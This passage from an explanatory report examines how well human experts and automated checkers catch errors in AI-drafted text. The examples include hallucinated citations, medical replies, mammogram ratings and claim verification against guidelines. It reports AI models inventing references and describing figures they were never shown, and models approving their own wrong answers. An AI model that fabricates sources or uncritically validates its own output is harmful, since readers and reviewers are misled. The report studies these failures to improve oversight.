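Researchers can also track whether later checks catch a faulty reference in a paper, which is seldom possible with court filings. Zhao and colleagues obtained records from arXiv, a site for papers that journals have not yet reviewed, where moderators screen submissions. They estimate that 79% of the nonexistent references passed moderation, although the moderators' job does not include auditing reference lists. They also traced 2,241 biology papers with unmatched references from an early online version to a journal,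 and found that 85% of the hallucinated references were still in the published articles.

Authors, editors and peer reviewers had therefore removed only about 15% of the unmatched references. The real catch rate may be somewhat higher, because some of these references are real works missing from the databases, and journals would be right to keep them. Correction after publication was rarer still. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

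Peer reviewers are experts in the subject, but they mainly judge a paper's methods and argument, and few journals ask them to look up every reference. The low catch rate may therefore reflect how rarely reviewers checked the sources, rather than how well they would have spotted errors if they had.

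## Whether expert reviewers notice the errors

The argument for reviewed AI content depends on qualified reviewers noticing the errors in a draft. Peer review is a poor test of this, because few journals ask reviewers to look up references. Researchers have instead given experts material with known errors, asked them to check it, and counted how many errors they catch.

### Automation bias and other reasons for missing an error

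Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, traces the idea from aviation research to medicine. *Black Box Warning* cites an older study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs, including blood thinners.

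Reviewers can miss errors for reasons other than automation bias. Suppose the draft leaflet gives a dose of 10 mg instead of the guideline's 5 mg, and the pharmacist approves it. She may not know the right dose, or she may have had only four minutes to check 40 claims, which is six seconds each. Or she may have skipped the check because the software had got hundreds of similar claims right. That trust is reasonable for a parking charge, where an error does little harm, but not for a dose. Her mistake is automation bias if she has the guideline open in front of her and still accepts the 10 mg because the software wrote it.

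Researchers can't tell these causes apart by counting missed errors, because the same wrong dose reaches the patient whatever the cause. They need to compare the results with those of reviewers working without the software, or of reviewers who believe a person produced the same content.

### Doctors reviewing patient messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to checking a leaflet. They asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained a serious error. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of the physicians missed each error. The 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one corrected all four.

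Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. One draft had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug, and only five physicians flagged the error.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since about two-thirds missed the average error, roughly a quarter must have edited the draft but left the error in. Edits to a text are therefore weak evidence that somebody checked it. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

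The experiment had no control group in which physicians reviewed a colleague's replies or answered the same patients without a draft, so some of those who missed the child's condition might have missed it anyway. The study was also small, and its patients were fictitious. But hospitals need reviewers to catch errors, so a catch rate of one-third would be alarming whatever the cause.

Physicians seem more selective in real use. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots seldom used the AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit them before sending. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real patient-doctor conversations, in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions or included inaccurate details. These findings don't show how many errors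 physicians missed.

### The same wrong mark under two labels

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came much closer to isolating automation bias. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers one student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were right. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh, and the others saw work that deserved a 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

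The list made the fair mark easy to work out, so lack of knowledge can't explain much of the result. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' marks were from the fair mark.

| Mark shown | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 when the work deserved 8 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 5 when the work deserved 2 | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The researchers found that the AI label widened the gap for harsh marks by 0.30 points, or 22%, after they adjusted for differences between the teachers. Without that adjustment, the difference was 0.2 points, or 14%. The label made no statistically significant difference for lenient marks, but the margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, an analysis of both groups together found that the label mattered more when the mark was harsh.

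The mark itself had a larger effect than the label. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points from the fair mark, so a gap of 1.4 means that teachers left nearly half of the error uncorrected even when they thought a colleague had made it. People tend to stay close to a number someone has given them, which psychologists call anchoring. A pharmacist who reads "10 mg" in a draft would be somewhat inclined to stay close to that dose even if a colleague had written it. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount whether they believed the same wrong advice came from an expert or from AI.

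The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it as less able and less fair than a human grader, and most were reluctant to let AI grade. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak, because the researchers asked about competence only after the teachers had given their marks, and the teachers still rated the human grader as more able when the mark was harsh.

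### Teaching videos and mammograms

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer might protect a reviewer from accepting its errors. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, then saw an AI's score and reasoning for each quality. The researchers had changed 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least 2 points, and analysed the 26 changed scores that an expert could show to be wrong from the video alone.

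The experts caught 44% of these errors and disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. The catch rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% when the score was wrong by 2 points to 41% at 3 points and 55% at 4 points. The scores were partly a matter of opinion, and the experts had often disagreed with one another before they saw the AI's scores, so ordinary disagreement probably accounts for some of the errors caught and some of the false alarms.

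In one video, the narrator placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it without AI, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. The experts missed it because they didn't know enough about the subject, so more suspicion of software would not have helped.

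Sánchez describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that had more striking results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated the likelihood of cancer in 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
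|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures overstate the harm because they compare the radiologists' readings after wrong suggestions with their readings after right ones, not with their unaided readings. Some of the difference comes from right suggestions helping. Even so, radiologists with years of experience misread most mammograms when the suggestion was wrong.

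### Evidence that review works

The best result for human review comes from *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), where review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Unlike most of the other experiments, this one tested the review of prose. But speech recognition often substitutes a similar-sounding word, which can leave a sentence that makes no sense. A language model's errors usually fit the sentence, so reviewers may find them harder to spot.

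In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) reported a trial of a more modern AI system, Google's experimental AMIE, using the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists then judged both assessments without knowing which was which. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assessments made with AMIE and 37.4% of the others.

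The cardiologists who used AMIE reported a hallucination of likely clinical significance in 6.5% of cases, or seven patients. In one case, AMIE described a heart muscle abnormality that wasn't in the scan report, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists identify most of the system's hallucinations. The trial can't establish that, because it counted only the hallucinations they noticed. If they had missed seven more, they would have caught only half, and the reported figure would still have been 6.5%.

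The trial is much stronger evidence that a doctor who reviews AI advice can do better than a doctor working alone. Any hallucination that ended up in an assessment should have counted against the assisted group, yet that group had about half as many assessments with errors. This matters for the leaflet because the alternative to a reviewed AI draft is a human draft with errors of its own. The cardiologists had each patient's test results and original scans at hand, and a pharmacist would need the guideline open to be in a similarly good position.

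Experts can also trust AI too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and did not perform better on average when they had them. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people also gave the AI too little weight, but made less effort when it was confident. Someone can therefore be sceptical of AI in general and still check its most confident claims least carefully, and in a leaflet some of those claims may be wrong.

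### Expertise

Expertise helps most when reviewers can work out the answer without the AI. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that trainees and non-specialists agree more often with wrong AI output, and that people defer more to output when it is hard to verify.

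Professional training alone may not be enough for reviewers to notice errors. In experiments reported by DHInsights, an AI system classified patients by their sensitivity to a treatment. Doctors judged the treatment moderately effective even when patients healed at the same rate without it, much as lay people had in an earlier study. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and the others were uncertain, but the results give no reason to think that a reviewer who is good with technology will catch more errors.

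### Polish and missing information

Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident prose makes reviewers less careful, but found no study that tested this directly. A good test would put the same wrong dose into a fluent draft and a clumsy one, and compare how many reviewers caught it in each.

There is better evidence that reviewers struggle to notice what a machine leaves out. In a British study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually high number of AI errors. But unlike Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, it also tested the same people without AI, so the drop is a fair estimate of how much the prompts harmed those readers' detection in those cases.

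The readers may have taken a missing prompt as a sign that there was nothing to find. Similarly, a draft leaflet with good sections on missed doses and signs of bleeding might reassure a pharmacist, so that she doesn't notice that it leaves out painkillers. Two of the four errors that Biro and colleagues gave physicians were partly omissions, because the drafts left out urgent advice that the patient's symptoms called for.

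### Explanations

If an AI system explains its answer, a reviewer could in principle find an error by following the reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

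Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, by 12.2 percentage points over the group without AI and 7.2 points over the group that saw only a diagnosis. The researchers conclude that such reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures for wrong diagnoses don't support this well. When the model was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time if it gave step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% of the time if it gave only the diagnosis. The reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases versus 75%), which could explain much of the improvement. The list of five clearly did harm, since radiologists who saw it followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time.

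*AI Transparency Paradox*, by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, more clearly separates the benefit of AI explanations from their harm. In 3,855 decisions by 257 medical students, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by 0.9 × 4.3 − 0.1 × 4.6 = 3.4 points. But they would also make students worse at catching the AI's errors, which is the reviewer's job. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly reports that showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of its biased answers.

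An explanation is more useful if the reviewer can check it against something else. If the explanation is "The guideline recommends 5 mg on page 12", a pharmacist can check page 12. A paragraph on why 10 mg is suitable for most adults only gives her another reason to agree.

### Rare errors

Psychologists studying visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This low-prevalence effect matters for baggage screeners and for radiologists looking for cancer. Someone who rarely finds a target tends to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before reporting one. A pharmacist who has approved hundreds of correct claims in a row might start to read new ones the same way.

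According to Medical Economics, Biro and colleagues similarly suggested that physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were correct. They did not test this. A test would require showing the same errors to different reviewers, with many correct drafts mixed in for some reviewers and few for others. None of the experiments in this table varied the error rate this way, and all of them used high error rates.

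| Experiment | What experts reviewed | Share of AI output that was wrong | What experts did with wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Replies to patients | 22% | Caught about a third |
| Dong and colleagues | Scores for teaching videos | At least 22% | Caught 44% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Ratings of mammograms | 30% | Rated 20% to 46% correctly |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Diagnoses from scans | 20% to 35% | Followed 25% to 80% |

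Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reports that 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to patients in a 2024 study would have been unsafe without editing. Newer models probably produce fewer unsafe drafts. If the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, applies to text, reviewers in a hospital would catch a smaller share of errors than the reviewers in these experiments did.

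Better models could still leave fewer errors overall. Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts contain an error and reviewers catch half, so 100 faulty drafts go out. If a better model makes errors in only 20 drafts and reviewers catch just a quarter of those, 15 go out. Readers would be much safer, but nearly all of the improvement would come from the model, because reviewers would catch only 5 faulty drafts instead of 100.

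False alarms could add to the problem. Suppose two of the leaflet's 40 claims are false, and the pharmacist performs like the experts in *EduPanel*, with a catch rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. She would catch about one false claim and query about four true ones. If four out of five queries are unnecessary, she may well start to raise fewer.

### Whether warnings help

Warning people that AI makes mistakes takes little effort, and many organisations already do it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that Boston University researchers tested warnings on students who used ChatGPT. Students warned about inaccurate summaries of academic sources were significantly more likely to verify them. A warning about complex mathematics had no significant effect, and few students checked the answers. Some said they already trusted AI with mathematics,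 and some said the time limit had stopped them from checking more.

The warning about summaries is encouraging for anyone who publishes AI prose, because it described a specific fault and students acted on it. But the result is about how often they checked, not how many errors they found.

General warnings look less useful. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but the experts still missed 56% of the planted errors. The study had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat. Lawyers have had several years of publicity about invented cases, yet some have filed new ones soon after a judge caught the previous ones.

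Longer training has had similar results. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. One group received deliberately wrong advice on half of its cases, and the other received the model's unmodified advice. Patel, in a newsletter on health care, reports a diagnostic score of 84.9% for the group with unmodified advice and a score 14 percentage points lower for the group given errors. Both groups could consult the model, so the difference comes from the errors in its advice, not from exposure to AI, as Patel claims. As Sánchez notes, every physician in the trial had taken the course, so it shows that trained people still fall for wrong advice, but not whether untrained people would have done worse.

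Scientific American reports that in an experiment at the Wharton School, feedback after each question and cash for correct answers both made people less likely to follow faulty AI, but neither eliminated the problem. Reviewers of published text rarely get feedback that quickly. A pharmacist who misses a wrong dose in a leaflet may never hear about it, so the next leaflet will seem just as safe to approve.

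### From grades and diagnoses to prose

Only some of this evidence comes from studies of prose. The physicians in Biro and colleagues' study and the reviewers of speech-recognition notes worked on the kind of text hospitals produce, and the Boston students checked summaries. The experiments with teachers, video experts and radiologists concern marks, scores and diagnoses. These experiments are better for identifying causes, because the right answer is known and researchers can change one thing at a time, but the share of errors caught in them may not apply to a leaflet.

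Prose is harder to review than a mammogram in one respect. A radiologist rating a mammogram must answer a specific question, but a pharmacist reviewing a leaflet can understand and approve "Take one tablet twice a day with food" without asking whether "with food" is right. However, she can look up most of the leaflet's claims in the guideline, while a radiologist often has only judgement to go on. Anchoring and deference to software probably affect both reviewers, but the pharmacist can easily overcome them by opening the source for every claim.

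The number of errors that remain after review therefore depends heavily on how the reviewer works. Suppose again that the leaflet contains two false claims and that the pharmacist's chances of catching them are independent. If she catches errors as often as Biro and colleagues' physicians did, she will find both about 11% of the time. If she matches the 88% reduction in the speech-recognition notes, she will find both about 77% of the time, so nearly a quarter of such leaflets will still go out with at least one false claim.

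## What automated checks can and cannot find

A pharmacist can catch most false claims by opening the source for each one, but that takes time. Software can do some of this work quickly and cheaply. It can check whether a cited item exists, split a text into claims and test each one against a source, or use a second model to critique the whole draft.

### Looking up a citation

Lookups work best on citations with a fixed format. American lawyers cite a court decision by its name, the volume and series of law reports it appears in, and its first page. The software looks up that volume, series and page in a database and compares the name it finds with the name in the text.

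Liu and colleagues, the Princeton researchers who counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, checked thousands of citations written by ChatGPT models. One read "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". A case does start on page 348 of that volume, but it is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.*

*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, divides false legal citations into five types. A database lookup can identify two of them, an invented case and a mismatched name. For the other three, a person or a model has to read the decision.

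To test models on all five, the study planted errors in excerpts from real briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting became widespread, and added some false case summaries that older models had written. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court decisions.

| Type of false citation | What settles it | Caught by GPT-5 | Caught by Claude Opus 4.8 |
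|---|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | Lookup | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name belongs to a different case | Lookup | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page number is wrong | Reading a copy with page numbers | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation is not in the decision | Reading the decision | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The decision does not support the point | Reading the decision | 83.2% | 66.4% |

The perfect score on nonexistent cases is less impressive because the researchers had invented the series of law reports as well as the numbers. A fake citation to a real series would be a harder test. Wrong page numbers were hard to detect partly because free databases often leave out the official page numbers.

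GPT-5 caught more errors than Claude Opus 4.8 but also raised more false alarms. Only 41% of the passages it flagged contained real errors, compared with 76% for Claude. Errors were much more common in the test than in most briefs, and a larger share of the flags would be false in a document with fewer errors.

Some false alarms come from gaps in the database. The test included 132 real citations that a CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false, GPT-5 25% and Claude about 11%. When a lookup finds nothing, a reviewer should search elsewhere before calling the citation fake.

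Software can look up the blood-thinner leaflet's six references in a medical index in the same way, but it has to compare every detail. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), three models got 80% to 89% of the details right in the reference entries they wrote, but only 46% to 54% of the entries were entirely correct. Even a perfect match shows only that the source exists, so a lookup would have approved the real but irrelevant cases in the corrected asylum brief.

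### Testing each claim against a source

To find an unsupported claim, software has to compare the claim with the source's text. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a system that does this on 160 questions about four European guidelines. GPT-5.4 wrote each answer from its weights alone, so that errors would occur naturally. The check then had four steps:

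1. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims that each stated one fact.
2. For each claim about a guideline, a search program retrieved the five most similar passages.
3. GPT-4.1-mini used only those passages to label the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
4. GPT-5.4 rewrote any refuted claims, and the check started again, with at most three rounds of correction.

The whole process cost less than two cents per answer.

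Only 284 of the 606 claims that the system refuted in its first round were hallucinations. In 235 cases the checker was wrong, and in the rest the claim matched another source or a different version of the guideline. Automatic rewriting made these false alarms harmful, because the system sometimes replaced a correct claim with a false one. The final answers still contained 49 real errors that the checker had flagged, and 17 of them came from the correction step. A hospital would do better to show the pharmacist each flag with its passage and let her decide.

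To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, the researchers sampled 300 claims it had labelled "supported". GPT-5.4 judged them again from the same passages and disputed 11. An internist who co-wrote the study then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the others without seeing either model's verdict.

| Accepted claims | Reviewed | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two automated judges disagreed | 11 | 3 | 27.3% |
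| The two automated judges agreed | 89 | 2 | 2.2% |

Five of the 100 claims checked were wrong, but disputed claims were heavily overrepresented in that sample. Weighting the error rates for disputed and undisputed claims by their shares of the 300 gives an estimated miss rate of 11/300 × 27.3% + 289/300 × 2.2% = 3.2%. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 6.7%.

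Disagreement between two judges is a good guide to where people should look. If one accepts a claim and the other refutes it, at least one has made a mistake, and it may be the one that accepted it. At the study's rates, 1,000 claims accepted by the first judge would include about 32 wrong ones. The second judge would dispute about 37 of the 1,000, including 10 of the wrong ones, so it would dispute 31% of the wrong claims but only 3% of the right ones.

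A pharmacist who read only those 37 claims would find almost a third of the errors. The other 22 would be among the 963 claims that both judges had accepted, so she would still need to check the doses they agreed on. The 27.3% is based on only three errors, so the true figure could be as low as 10% or as high as 57%.

Masimov and colleagues report that 1.7% of final answers contained real errors. The true rate is probably much higher, because this figure counts only errors that the checker still flagged. They also estimate that about 452 of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted were wrong, which would average about one wrong claim for every four of the 1,920 answers.

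Newer models can do very well when they have the right evidence. The system described in *SciTrue* (2026), which includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, scored 96.2% on a test of scientific claims with the evidence supplied. The system improved its score by using the fact that the test's items came in pairs, which it could not do when checking a leaflet.

Finding the right passages can be harder than judging them. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models missed most of the contradictions that a human evaluator had found in full papers. GPT-5 found 12 of 13 when the researchers isolated the relevant passages, but in a new draft nobody knows in advance which two passages conflict.

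### Asking a second model to criticise the draft

A model that reads the whole draft and lists its problems might flag a missing warning, which a claim-by-claim check cannot do. It can also look for contradictions and bad reasoning. Most tests of such AI reviewers use scientific papers with known errors.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) tested two models on 55 computer science manuscripts containing 145 planted errors, such as a number in the abstract that contradicted the results. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the text, tables and figures. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

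The models were Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, which were well behind the best available by August 2026. Stronger models have done much better in three other studies:

- Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields. They compared giving a model the whole paper at once with having it check one passage at a time against a running summary.
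- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, partly by deleting important information.
- Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, used 29 real errors in mathematics and computer science papers that their authors had later corrected or retracted. Google's tool divides a paper into sections, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and uses web searches to check its own comments.

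| Study | Reviewer | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alharbi | Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, ordinary review | 12.1% |
| Alharbi | The same models, told to verify | 22.2% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, whole paper at once | 59.8% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-5.5, one passage at a time | 71.6% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5, whole paper at once | 71% |
| Jayaram and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole paper at once | 55.2% |
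| Jayaram and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's tool | 89.7% |

The studies used different papers and errors, so the table can't show exactly how much of the improvement came from better models, but it does show that Alharbi's figures are a poor guide to what stronger models can do. The method also matters, since GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each caught many more errors when the software divided the paper into parts. Companies have since released stronger models, which may catch more.

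Automated checks still had trouble finding missing information. Litvak ran the papers through 11 systems, and seven of the 100 errors, all omissions, went undetected by all of them. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the authors' statement that they had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged that some measures might be unreported. A checklist can make an omission easier to find because software can use the text to answer a specific question, such as "Does the leaflet warn about painkillers?" *VeriHarness* (2026) likewise lists human-written checks among the things that help a model detect a missing requirement.

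AI reviewers also make comments that are wrong or trivial. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers while catching 71 planted errors. Litvak did not check the other comments, some of which may have been right because the original papers had flaws of their own. Google offered its tool, then running on an older model, to authors at two conferences. Only 56% of respondents at one and 65% at the other said its feedback was mostly or entirely factual.

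A reviewer that makes fewer false comments may also miss more problems. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared models' comments on scientific papers with experts' judgements. GPT-5.4 had the highest precision. About 94% of its comments were correct, but it raised only 27% of the points that human reviewers had made.

Adding software to filter out the false comments may not work well either. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted false statements into human-written reviews of papers, and four existing hallucination detectors did little better than chance at identifying the altered reviews. The pharmacist would therefore have to check both the draft and an AI reviewer's comments against the guideline.

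### Whether models share blind spots

Checking a draft with a second model may add little if both models have learned the same false association. Such overlap is common, even between models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The overlap was greater between more accurate models. Some overlap would occur among any test takers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but it still makes a second model less useful as a check.

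More recent models have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had several models grade essays, chatbot replies and other texts. One of them, Jev, differs from ordinary language models because it outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Even so, on Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched Jev's, compared with an expected 50.3% if their errors had been independent. Larger models from the same companies repeated those errors too.

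An "error" in that study was a grade that differed from the human raters'. The models may have shared a stricter grading standard, so their errors probably overlap less when they check facts such as doses.

A model may be especially bad at checking its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small models answered questions about medical images and then judged the answers in a new session. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. All six were more likely to accept their own errors than other models' errors, even though they weren't told which model had written each answer.

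Different models catch some different errors. In Litvak's study, all the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 100 errors, compared with 71 for the best one alone. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, the six models together caught 83.3%, compared with 71.6% for the best one. But combining the models' comments would also include all their false alarms.

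It is harder to show that the gain from adding a second model comes from the difference between the models rather than the strength of the second one. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Some of the records for Claude's reviews were also incomplete.

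Access to sources is the best answer to the objection about shared blind spots. A model that associates Barack Obama with Chicago may accept that he was born there, but it has good reason to reject the claim after reading a biography that names Honolulu. *VeriHarness* argues that even the model that wrote a draft can find errors in it by looking up or recalculating a specific claim. In the Princeton test, GPT-5 caught 58.2% of the false citations without tools and 84.4% when it could search for the cases and read them. GPT-5 hadn't written those citations, so the test doesn't show how well a model with sources can judge its own errors.

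A model can miss errors even when it has the source. In Jin and colleagues' study, models could see each image again while judging answers, but they still accepted most of the wrong ones. When the researchers hid the proposed answer and had the model solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error 79.0% of the time.

A narrow question about the image worked better. For the leaflet's dosing chart, the question could be "How many doses a day does the chart show?", which doesn't reveal the draft's answer. The software could then compare the response with the draft. In the study, such questions exposed 23.9% of the errors the models had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the correct answers.

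Two checks that use the same source also share its weaknesses. In Masimov and colleagues' study, both judges read the same five passages, so a search that missed the relevant passage could mislead both. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) advises using a different family of models, outside evidence or other tools when repeated checks tend to miss the same errors. For example, if a hospital's guideline misprints a dose, every model relying on the guideline alone would probably approve it, but comparing the guideline with the manufacturer's prescribing information could expose the error.

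## How to arrange a review so that few errors remain

A pharmacist who checks the leaflet will miss some errors, and so will software. The argument for reviewed AI content holds only if several checks together leave few errors, and that depends largely on how often the checks miss the same ones.

### What a second reader adds

Suppose each of the leaflet's 40 claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a draft contains two errors on average. If errors occur independently, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A reader who catches 60% of errors cuts the chance that any one claim is wrong to 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. The chance that at least one error remains is then 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or 55%.

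| Review | Chance that a claim is still wrong | Average errors left | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2 | 87% |
| One reader, who catches 60% | 2% | 0.8 | 55% |
| A second reader catches 60% of what the first missed | 0.8% | 0.32 | 27% |
| A second reader catches 20% of what the first missed | 1.6% | 0.64 | 48% |

The second reader may be equally skilled in the last two rows, able to catch 60% of the errors if she worked alone on the original draft. In the last row, however, she would catch 87% of the errors the first reader caught and only 20% of those he missed.

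The calculation assumes that every claim is equally likely to be wrong, that no reader turns a right claim into a wrong one, and that the leaflet leaves nothing out. It also treats errors as unrelated. In practice they cluster, because a model that draws on an old guideline may get several doses wrong. Clustering doesn't change the average number of errors, but it makes both a leaflet with no errors and one with many more likely.

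The assumption most likely to fail is that the second reader catches as large a share of the errors the first reader missed as of all the errors in the draft. Errors that are hard to see are more likely to survive the first reading, so two readers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other.

Adding readers is also an inefficient way to make up for a bad draft. If 5% of the draft's claims are wrong, it would take four independent readers, each catching 60% of errors, to reduce the chance that any error remains to 5%. If only 1% were wrong, a single reader would leave a 15% chance, which is lower than two independent readers would achieve with the worse draft.

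### How independent second checks are

A second reader's misses can be nearly independent of the first's. Researchers who review the medical literature screen thousands of abstracts for relevant studies, often with two people working separately. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a trial in which one screener found 86.6% of the relevant studies and two found 97.5%, so the second person found about 81% of what the first had missed. If their misses had been fully independent, two screeners would have found 98.2%.

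Hospital wards have had much worse results. Nurses often have to check a colleague's drug dose before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports an observational study in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the second nurse already knew what the first had concluded, and these checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

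*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of nurses in children's wards, describes the second check as "performative at best". Nurses were short of time, and some thought the check was unnecessary for familiar drugs. One asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts.

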